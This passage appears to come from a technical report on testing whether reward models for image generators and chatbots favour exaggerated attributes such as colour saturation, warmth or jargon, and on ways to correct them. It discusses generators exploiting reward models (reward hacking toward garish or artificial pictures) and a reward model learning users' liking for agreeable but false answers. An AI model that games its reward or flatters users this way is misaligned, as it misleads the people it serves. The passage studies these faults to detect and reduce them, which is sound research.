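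### Who judges, and what they are asked

The reward model scores every version with the same caption, and people compare the same files. The result can depend on which people are chosen. In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, 72 psychology students and 75 art and design students rated paintings in their original colours and with 50–80% more saturation. With the stronger colours, the psychology students' average liking rose from 46.5 to 49.4 out of 100, while the art students' average did not change significantly (49.8 to 49.2). A reward model that slightly favoured the stronger colours would therefore match the psychology students but not the art students.

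Judges who resemble the raters behind the training data can show whether the reward model learned those raters' taste. To find out whether the reward model's scores also suit the people who will use the generator, a developer needs judgments from those people as well.

The judges should answer the same question and see the same prompt as the original raters, since the wording of instructions affects people's choices. They should choose between two versions, because reward models learn from choices and because rating each version separately might be less sensitive. *Effects of visual diet on colour discrimination and preference* compared rating with ranking for coloured patterns. Preference peaked in the same place with both methods, but ratings seemed to pick up less of the variation in preference. This is some evidence that ratings and comparisons agree about peaks, although the patterns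 differed in their mix of hues, not in the strength of one colour.

There is little evidence on how long judges should look. In the study of paintings, average liking did not differ significantly between a 100-millisecond glimpse and unlimited viewing. But the glimpse always came first, and people saw one painting at a time. A difference in colour might affect a quick choice most when the two versions are side by side. Mannering and colleagues found that participants who spent longer on their survey tended to favour attractive faces less, though not significantly. A careful researcher would ask one group for quick choices and another for unhurried ones.

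The judges should not know which attribute is under study. Someone who saw all five versions of a beach would soon guess, so each judge should see only one pair from any photograph, in random left-right order. Adding pairs that differ in sharpness or framing can help disguise the purpose. Five levels give ten pairs per photograph, so 200 photographs with five judges per pair require 10,000 choices. This is feasible, since Goyal and colleagues collected 9,253 choices from 157 people, or about 59 each.

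### Why photographs are the unit of analysis

Ten thousand choices are a smaller sample than the number suggests, because they concern only 200 photographs. Judges who look at the same pair tend to agree because of what is in it. If 1,000 people judged two versions of a single beach photograph, we would learn a lot about that photograph but little about others. Scoring the same picture again with the reward model would add nothing, because the score would be identical.

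The researcher should therefore reduce the five choices about a pair to one result, such as the majority's choice, and treat each photograph as one observation when calculating the uncertainty. If the more vivid version wins 30% of the time, treating all 1,000 choices as independent gives a 95% interval of 27–33%, while using one result for each of the 200 photographs gives 24–36%. Mannering and colleagues instead averaged by participant, which suited their question about people in general. A researcher who wants to generalise to both new photographs and new judges can repeatedly resample both and see how much the result varies.

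The photographs also need to be split, with some used to find the preferred level and the rest used to test the reward model. Suppose people like levels 2 and 3 equally. One will win by chance, and a comparison on the same photographs will then make the other look worse than it is. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used this kind of split for a related purpose. They fitted their predictions on 30% of the items, tested them on the other 70%, and repeated the random split 50 times.

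### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. A researcher has already identified level 2 as the preferred level on a separate set of photographs. The test uses 200 new ones, each at saturation levels from 0 (very pale) to 4 (garish), and five people judge each pair. The table gives the share of photographs in which each level beats level 2:

| Level compared with level 2 | Majority of people choose it | Reward model scores it higher |
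|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 6% |
| 1 | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 41% | 62% |
| 4 | 30% | 65% |

People prefer level 2 to every other level. They choose level 4 over level 2 in 60 cases (30%, with a 95% interval of 24–36%). The whole interval is below 50%, so shared taste can't explain a reward model that usually favours level 4. People also clearly reject the palest version, so saturation matters to them.

The reward model scores level 4 higher than level 2 in 130 photographs (65%, interval 58–72%). The interval excludes 50%, the rate expected if the model favoured neither level. In at least 130 − 60 = 70 photographs (35%), the model scores level 4 higher while most people choose level 2.

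After double editing, the reward model still chooses level 4 in 122 cases (61%, 54–68%), so the editor's side effects can't explain the whole preference. One possible side effect is clipping, where strong saturation pushes the reds of a dress beyond what a screen can display and the editor replaces many shades with one. Lowering the saturation doesn't bring the lost shades back, so the double-edited version of level 2 has the same flat patches as level 4 and differs only in colour. The fall from 65% to 61% could be a small effect of clipping or chance. People should judge the double-edited pairs too, in case they rejected level 4 for its flat patches rather than its colour.

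The last control is an edit that changes nothing visible, such as opening a photograph in the editor and saving it again. The saved version scores higher than the original in 52% of cases (45–59%). This rules out a large bonus for passing through the editor, but not a small one.

Like skew, these shares don't measure how far ahead the winner is. An average lead of 0.4 points for level 4 predicts that about 60% of people would choose it, and a lead of 0.02 predicts barely more than half. Both predictions are wrong, but a developer who trains a generator on the scores has more reason to worry about the first.

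### From results to conclusions

The same test can lead to five conclusions:

| Reward model | People | Controls | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks at the same level as people | Clear peak within the range | Result holds | Shared taste |
| Peaks at a higher level than people | Clear peak within the range | Result holds | Exaggeration |
| Score changes with the attribute | Nearly indifferent between all levels | Result holds | Irrelevant cue |
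| Seems to favour higher levels | Any pattern | Preference disappears after double editing, or an invisible edit wins about as often | Artefact |
| Peak uncertain | Peak uncertain, or still rising at the top level | Controls too imprecise or in conflict | Undecided; any one of these is enough |

An interval that includes 50% does not show that people are indifferent. If they chose the vivid version in 50% of 200 photographs, the interval would be 43–57%, so they could still have a modest preference either way. Narrowing it to 45–55% takes about 385 photographs. If both curves are still rising at level 4, the researcher has to make a level 5, because the level people like best is above the range tested.

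A score that keeps rising past the level people like best could result from missing examples, peak shift, or a link between saturated colours and some other quality in the training data, so one can't tell the cause from the rise alone.

### What the curves predict about selection

A reward model can favour exaggerated outputs without doing any harm if the generator never produces them. Choi and colleagues developed a way to estimate the effect of selection in advance, from outputs that have both a score and several human ratings. They consider a gentle form of selection that makes higher-scoring outputs gradually more common. If d is the resulting KL divergence, the average human rating changes by approximately

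A√d + Bd

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues. B is usually negative when the gains fade. A is √2 times the covariance between the ratings and the scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are symmetric around their average, B is the average product of the rating's deviation from its mean and the squared standardised score, so it is negative when people dislike the outputs with extreme scores.

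Suppose people's liking is −(z − 2)², where z is the saturation level, and the score rises linearly with z. If the generator produces levels 0, 1 and 2 equally often, A is 2.31 and B is −0.33, so selection with d = 0.1 raises average liking by about 0.70. If it produces all five levels equally often, A is 0 and B is −1.4, so the same selection lowers average liking by 0.14. The reward model is the same in both cases, but only the second generator produces pictures more saturated than people like best.

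On human-rated summaries, translations and stories, this forecast had a smaller error than one that used A alone. But Choi and colleagues checked it only up to d = 0.1, and even keeping the better of two outputs gives a KL divergence of about 0.19. When they trained a language model, the improvement, as measured by another reward model, was about half of what the idealised selection would have given. A developer can use the method to predict that gains will fade, but not to predict where strong optimisation will end.

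### Published tests are few

Published studies usually include only part of the full test. None of those below had both people and a reward model judge the same outputs at several controlled levels of one attribute.

Kirk and colleagues provide the best curve of human ratings. They assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to one of the five versions of the chatbot and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging it was. Appeal peaked at a strength of 0.5 and fell at 1.0, so people have a preferred level of warmth in a chatbot. Ratings of helpfulness hardly depended on warmth.

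The study did not score the conversations with a reward model. Someone could do this now and see whether the scores also drop as warmth rises from 0.5 to 1.0. The researchers did use GPT-4.1 to estimate where 100 existing chatbots fall on the same scale. By this estimate, the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, below the level people like best, although the trend was upward.

Tests of colour on people give less consistent results. In *Contextual decoupling in color preference*, people rated workshop interiors at several levels of saturation, and the most intense version scored lower than several moderate ones. Eye-tracking suggested that intense colours could attract a lot of attention without making a room seem better to work in. This matters for quick comparisons, where attracting attention may be enough to win. *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance* (2022)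 instead reports a general preference for more saturated images. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the preferred level could differ between photographs and rooms, or the second study may not have tested saturation far enough above that level.

*Guidance Matters* reports scores for pictures generated at guidance scales of 5.5, 10, 15 and 20, a range that ends in over-saturation. For an astronaut riding a horse, HPSv2's scores were 31.45, 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60. The score rose at every step, but by less each time, and the last step added only 0.03. Most of the other scores tested also rose over this range, but PickScore and the LAION predictor did not. Without human choices at the same four settings, we can't tell whether HPSv2 kept rising past the level people like best. Even if it did, saturation might not be the reason, because guidance also changes how well a picture matches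 the prompt.

Human ratings and automatic scores can follow similar curves even if people and the model don't share the same taste. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) plotted human ratings and a judge model's scores against sharpness, contrast, saturation and other attributes in six image datasets. The two sets of curves had broadly similar shapes, and both generally rose with sharpness. However, the curves compared different photographs rather than versions of the same one, so the sharper photographs may have been better in other ways. Ordinary datasets may also contain few oversharpened photographs.

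Goyal and colleagues' results come closer to the pattern expected from exaggeration. They compared ATune's edits with those of two retouchers trained on expert edits of the same photo collections. Eight of nine automatic quality scores were higher for ATune, but people chose its edits only 46.3% of the time (41.5–51.2%). The interval includes 50%, so people may have had no preference, but they clearly didn't strongly prefer ATune. The cause is hard to identify because the edits differed in many attributes at once. Three of the nine scores were also used to build ATune, which could have raised its results on those three. These scores predict image quality, so the result may not apply to reward models such as PickScore.

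### When people disagree

People may not share a single preferred level. Suppose 60% of judges like saturation level 2 best, the other 40% like level 4 best, and each judge's liking for a level is minus the square of its distance from their favourite. Level 2 would beat level 3 in a vote, with 60%, but level 3 would have the higher average liking, at −1.0 against −1.6, because it is only one level from everyone's favourite. A reward model that peaks at level 3 would therefore be exaggerating if judged by votes, but correct if judged by average ratings. The researcher has to decide which standard to use before seeing the results.

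*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) argues that a single score can't represent divided preferences like these, and presents a reward model that gives a range of possible scores. In one example, 100 scores drawn for the same answer fell into several separate groups, while the reward model ArmoRM gave the same score every time. One example doesn't show that the groups correspond to real differences between people, though. A simpler precaution is to publish the share of judges who chose each level along with the majority's choice.

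It also helps to have a second panel judge the same pairs. If the two panels' majorities differ on 25% of photographs, a reward model that disagrees with the first panel on 30% is only slightly worse than a second group of people at matching the first. If the panels differ on only 5%, the same reward model is much worse.

### When the preferred level depends on the prompt

Average curves can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half of the photographs are sunsets, which people like best at level 3, and half are portraits, which they like best at level 1. If liking falls equally fast on both sides of each peak, the average human curve peaks at level 2. A reward model that peaks at level 2 for every photograph would match this average peak but favour overly vivid portraits and overly pale sunsets. The researcher should therefore compare the peaks separately for each kind of picture. These groups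 should be chosen in advance, and they should be large because five judges are too few to locate the peak reliably for a single photograph.

The researcher could also vary the prompt by pairing the same five versions once with the caption "a faded old holiday photograph" and once with "a vivid holiday photograph". People should prefer a lower level with the first caption. If the reward model's peak moves less than people's does, the model may favour exaggeration for one request and not for the other. The editor cannot cause any change between captions, because both use the same files.

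### When people's choices are themselves mistaken

The test treats human choices as the standard, but people may later regret what they chose. In the first session with Kirk and colleagues' chatbots, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Participants with the warmer versions had grown used to them, while those with the colder versions had come to like them more. The warmer versions also increased people's wish for AI companionship in future, but using them for a month brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

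Developers typically collect preferences from single interactions, when warmth appeals most. A reward model that matched first-session ratings would still rank the warmer versions correctly after a month, but it would overstate how much people prefer them. It would also reward warmth despite its having no apparent benefit for people's wellbeing. The same scores can therefore match people's taste by one human standard and be too high by another.

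People's stated priorities may leave out things that influence their choices, so asking them what they want in general doesn't solve the problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people reported in a survey with how they rated AI responses. Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. It is not obvious whether people's choices or their stated priorities are the better guide to what they want.

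For some attributes, what users like is the wrong standard. If a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief about a medicine, the user may prefer that answer to a correction. Judges who know the facts can rate the same answers for accuracy, which gives a second curve. If the reward model's score peaks at the level users like best, and that level is higher than the one the judges rate highest, the model has learned the users' preference, including their mistakes.

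## Can the preference be removed without losing what the reward model gets right?

A reward model's preference for an attribute is easy to weaken, but harder to weaken by the right amount. Suppose people like pictures best at detail level 6 and the reward model's score peaks at 8. A good repair would move the peak to 6. A repair that moved it to 4 would make the reward model favour pictures that are too plain, but it would still pass a test that only checks whether the preference for detail has weakened.

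A convincing repair has to meet four requirements:

- The repaired score passes the multi-level test, so it peaks where people's liking does.
- The reward model still predicts human choices as well as before, including on pairs where people want more of the attribute.
- It still gives high scores to a strong effect when the prompt requests one, such as a garish poster.
- A generator retrained with the repaired score produces outputs that people like better, because training can find faults that no fixed test set contains.

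Developers can retrain the reward model, adjust its scores afterwards, or add a second score or a limit when they train the generator.

### Retraining on pairs where the overdone version loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched their reward models' training data for pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the attribute, and kept the chosen answer as the preferred one. They retrained each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute. For jargon and lists, they also mixed in 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the new data from differing too much from real conversations.

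Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Results on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, hardly changed. The effects on individual attributes, in percentage points, were uneven:

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
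|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Vagueness and jargon account for the whole average improvement, since the other three changes add up to a slight worsening. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the results before and after retraining as separate samples even though both came from the same pairs. Even so, there is no clear evidence that the reward models agreed with people more often about length after retraining.

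The results for lists and agreement look like overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and agreeable answers slightly less often. Retraining lowered both rates, moving the models away from people's preferences. This follows from the method, because only the losing answer in each new pair has the attribute. From such pairs, the models learn that any jargon is worse than none, but not that a little may be fine and a lot too much. To learn that a moderate amount is best, they would also need pairs in which an answer loses for having too little.

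A reward model can also choose an attribute less often without getting better at predicting when people want it. If the reward models' choices on jargon were unrelated to people's, the fall in skew from 47.5% to 21.7% would by itself lower miscalibration by about 15 points, from 49% to 34%. The actual fall was 17 points. For length, the same calculation predicts a fall of 5 points, and the actual fall was 3.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing these attributes less often overall, and little came from matching people's preferences better on individual answers.

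Correcting several attributes at once worked about as well. The researchers pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness and retrained on all of them. Skew towards jargon fell to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%. Skew towards length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

A stable benchmark score is weak evidence that nothing was lost. If the use of lists determines the better response in 5% of a benchmark's pairs, and the repaired model gets an extra tenth of those pairs wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs from the same instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. Testing them on jargon added by human writers would be stricter. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a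 generator with the repaired reward models, so the effect on a generator's outputs is unknown.

### Adjusting the score afterwards

Retraining a reward model takes new data and computing time. Mannering and colleagues instead left the reward model alone and corrected its scores for the attractiveness of the face. Let S be the original score, A the attractiveness that a separate network predicts, and Ŝ the adjusted score. The adjustment is a straight line:

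Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

The researchers chose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term grows as the adjusted scores move away from the original ones. In the second term, I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if they are independent. The constant λ sets the weight given to independence.

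In an invented example, two portraits score 9.0 and 8.4, and their predicted attractiveness is 0.9 and 0.3. With β₀ = −1, each loses as many points as its attractiveness, so both end up at 8.1. (β₁ shifts every score equally and doesn't affect comparisons.)

For each combination of reward model and generator, the researchers fitted the line on 1,000 pictures and tested it on another 9,000. With HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations after adjustment ranged from −0.01 to 0.11. This required only small changes to the scores. If the relationship is roughly linear, the HPSv3 adjustment would move a typical score by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the adjusted scores would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original ones.

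Adjusted scores that stay close to the originals can still be less accurate. The original gap of 0.6 between the two invented portraits predicts that 65% of people would choose the more attractive one. If 65% do, the original score was right, and the adjusted one, which predicts 50%, is wrong. Mannering and colleagues did not compare the adjusted scores with human choices. They wanted a score that depends on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it, and they regard people's preference for attractive faces as a bias to remove. The adjustment works well by that standard, but it does not correct exaggeration as defined here, which would mean removing only the part of the reward model's preference that exceeds people's own.

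The formula also subtracts the same amount whatever the prompt. Someone who asks for a glamorous portrait would need the adjustment switched off, and the test prompts did not mention attractiveness, so the tests don't cover this case. The researchers acknowledge that the adjusted score inherits the attractiveness predictor's biases. If the predictor overrates young faces, for example, the adjustment will penalise youth. The same predictor also supplied the values for both fitting and testing, so the results don't show how much the score still depends on attractiveness as people see it.

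No generator was retrained or guided with the adjusted score. The obvious experiment is to repeat the test using that score and the prompt for an unattractive face, and see whether the faces stay unattractive. Training would change the generator's pictures, so a line fitted to the original ones might stop working, and a developer would probably have to refit it during training.

Mannering and colleagues call the adjustment a partial remedy, because it doesn't stop the preference from entering the training data. They consider the effect of the raters' instructions to be the more durable finding, and suggest testing different wordings and asking raters to judge several qualities separately. Changing the instructions would at least avoid having to decide afterwards how much of the preference to subtract.

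### Adding a detector of unrealistic pictures

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and add a second score to the generator's training that penalises the unwanted result. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* did this with its detector of unrealistic pictures. To build the detector, the researchers used an automatic procedure to reword the question put to an existing vision-language model until its answers separated clean pictures from distorted ones. They needed only about 200 labelled pictures because this method did not involve training a network.

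They then repeated the training of Janus-Pro with the detector's score added to HPSv2's. GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 1:

| Version of the larger Janus-Pro | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Trained on HPSv2 and the detector | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The detector more than reversed the loss of realism, but it also removed over half of the gain in aesthetic quality. The researchers attribute the lower aesthetic rating to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, the images may not look worse to people, because GPT-4o, which gave the ratings, could itself favour stronger colours than people like. Settling this would require human ratings, which the study did not collect.

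The example pictures do have more balanced colours, but the detector's final question covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, not saturation. It also includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, which should protect some requests for strong effects. The researchers did not test such requests separately.

### Comparing with the untrained generator

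*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* tested how best to use its two detectors. One detects garbled text, and the other detects pictures that look more photographic than the original generator's picture for the same prompt.

The researchers preferred a veto, which cancels the preference reward when a detector finds a fault. Adding a bonus for passing these checks would be the simplest option, but a generator could then earn reward for an otherwise poor picture that passes them. Under the veto, if a picture's preference score is 1.2 standard deviations above average and the detector finds a drift towards photorealism, the score becomes 0. A score below average stays as it is, and a picture without faults earns nothing extra.

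With the Arena reward model, FLUX.2 won 63% of comparisons with its original version after training with the veto, and 53% after training with the bonus. With PickScore, the figures were 57% and 42%. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged these comparisons, and GPT-5.4 also favoured the veto with both reward models.

For each prompt, a language model first classified each fault as relevant or not, so that the veto would not penalise requested effects. Photorealism, for example, counts as a fault if the prompt is for a cartoon but not if it is for a photograph. Without this step, the win rate fell from 63% to 56% with the Arena reward model and stayed at 57% with PickScore.

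The rule against unrequested additions needed a similar step. When the researchers applied it to every prompt, it removed unwanted decoration but also left one picture with a flat white background. Applying it only to prompts that called for strict adherence raised the win rate from 60% to 64% with the Arena reward model and from 52% to 58% with PickScore. Two authors checked 400 prompts and disagreed with 20 of the 120 that the language model had labelled strict, so the rule would have been applied unnecessarily to about one in six of those prompts.

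The vetoes didn't improve FLUX.2's overall win rate, which was 64% without them and slightly lower with them. The versions with and without vetoes failed on different prompts, though, and averaging their weights produced a generator that won 66%. These win rates don't measure how much of the drift towards photorealism remained.

This is the only one of these image studies to test its retrained generators with many human votes. In blind comparisons on the Arena leaderboard, FLUX.2 rose from 1133 to 1202 points, equivalent to winning about 60% of matches against its original version. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to 1224, equivalent to about 53%. The votes show that a combination of rewards can improve a strong generator, whereas Gemini and GPT-5.4 judged that a preference score alone made it worse.

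The Arena scores are weaker evidence about exaggeration. FLUX.2 had already reached 1190 points without vetoes, and the further 12 points with them are within the margin of error. Ideogram-4 had no vetoes, because the researchers saw no clear sign of the faults that vetoes target. Arena votes are also the same kind of choice that the Arena reward model learned from. If visitors favour striking pictures in side-by-side comparisons, a generator could gain points by exaggerating.

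Another weakness of using the original generator as the reference is that its outputs may not be at the level people like. If its illustrations already look too photographic, a trained version that keeps them that way will pass.

### Penalising an artificial look

Li and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on two new rewards, their penalty for artificial-looking portraits and a score for content, clarity, colour and composition. Training on these two rewards alone did not work. The generator's content score, which falls when a picture has artificial traces, dropped from 0.63 to 0.51 out of 2.

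The researchers blame the similarity of the generated portraits. Their training method rewards each picture according to how it compares with others for the same prompt. If every portrait has the same oily skin, none can earn a higher reward for lacking it. So they put one real photograph into each group of twelve, as an example of what a higher-scoring picture looks like. With the photographs included, the content score was 0.61 using the older rewards, HPSv2.1 and CLIP, and 0.97 using the new rewards.

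So a detector can identify a fault, but training with it won't remove the fault if the generator never produces anything better. The content score is part of the new reward, so a generator trained on that reward should get a high content score. For a more independent check, five students compared 100 pairs of portraits and favoured the new generator over FLUX.1-dev and DanceGRPO for realism, aesthetics and match with the prompt. The result is encouraging, but the panel was very small.

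Every prompt in the study's visual comparison asked for photorealism. A reward that always scores the generated portrait below the photograph might also penalise a heavily retouched fashion portrait that a user wanted.

### Limiting how far the generator can move

A limit on KL divergence from the original generator doesn't require a detector or a list of faults, but it restricts improvement as well as exaggeration. Suppose the detail levels of a generator's pictures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and training can only shift the average. A shift of m levels then gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so a limit of 4.5 allows a shift of 3 levels. If the reward model always favours more detail, training will shift the average by the full 3 levels.

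Under the same limit, a generator that starts at level 3 would end at 6, where people like the pictures best, but one that starts at 5 would end at 8 and be worse than before. The limit doesn't change the score itself, so whether it helps depends on where the generator starts. This may be why a fixed limit is less useful for strong generators, which start closer to the preferred level.

The experimental evidence is old, and Gao and colleagues disagree with Lambert about whether a KL penalty helps. The October 2026 study of FLUX.2 and Ideogram-4 used small KL penalties but did not vary them, so it can't show how much they helped.

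### When a correction only seems to work

A faulty measurement can overstate how well a fix worked. Reber and colleagues used their double-rewrite method, RATE, to re-test a reward model whose developers had tried to reduce several biases. The model's preference for length had shrunk less than average scores suggested.

Suppose long answers score 0.8 points more than short ones on average before the repair and 0.3 more after it, but RATE estimates the effect of length itself at 0.2 before and 0.1 after. The gap has shrunk by 0.5 points, but only 0.1 of that comes from a weaker preference for length. The other 0.4 would come from the reward model giving lower scores for something else that long answers tend to have, such as useful detail. The developer would then mistake a loss of accuracy for part of the improvement.

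RATE also found signs that the reward model had started to penalise complexity. This may be because long answers are often complex, so training the model to penalise length also lowered the scores of complex answers. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had a similar problem, as they gave lower scores to correct solutions because they were padded.

A penalty on complexity may be justified, since participants in the jargon test mostly chose the plainer answer. To find out whether the penalty is stronger than people's own preference for plain answers, the developer would have to run the multi-level test on complexity too, even though the repair wasn't meant to change how the reward model scores complexity.
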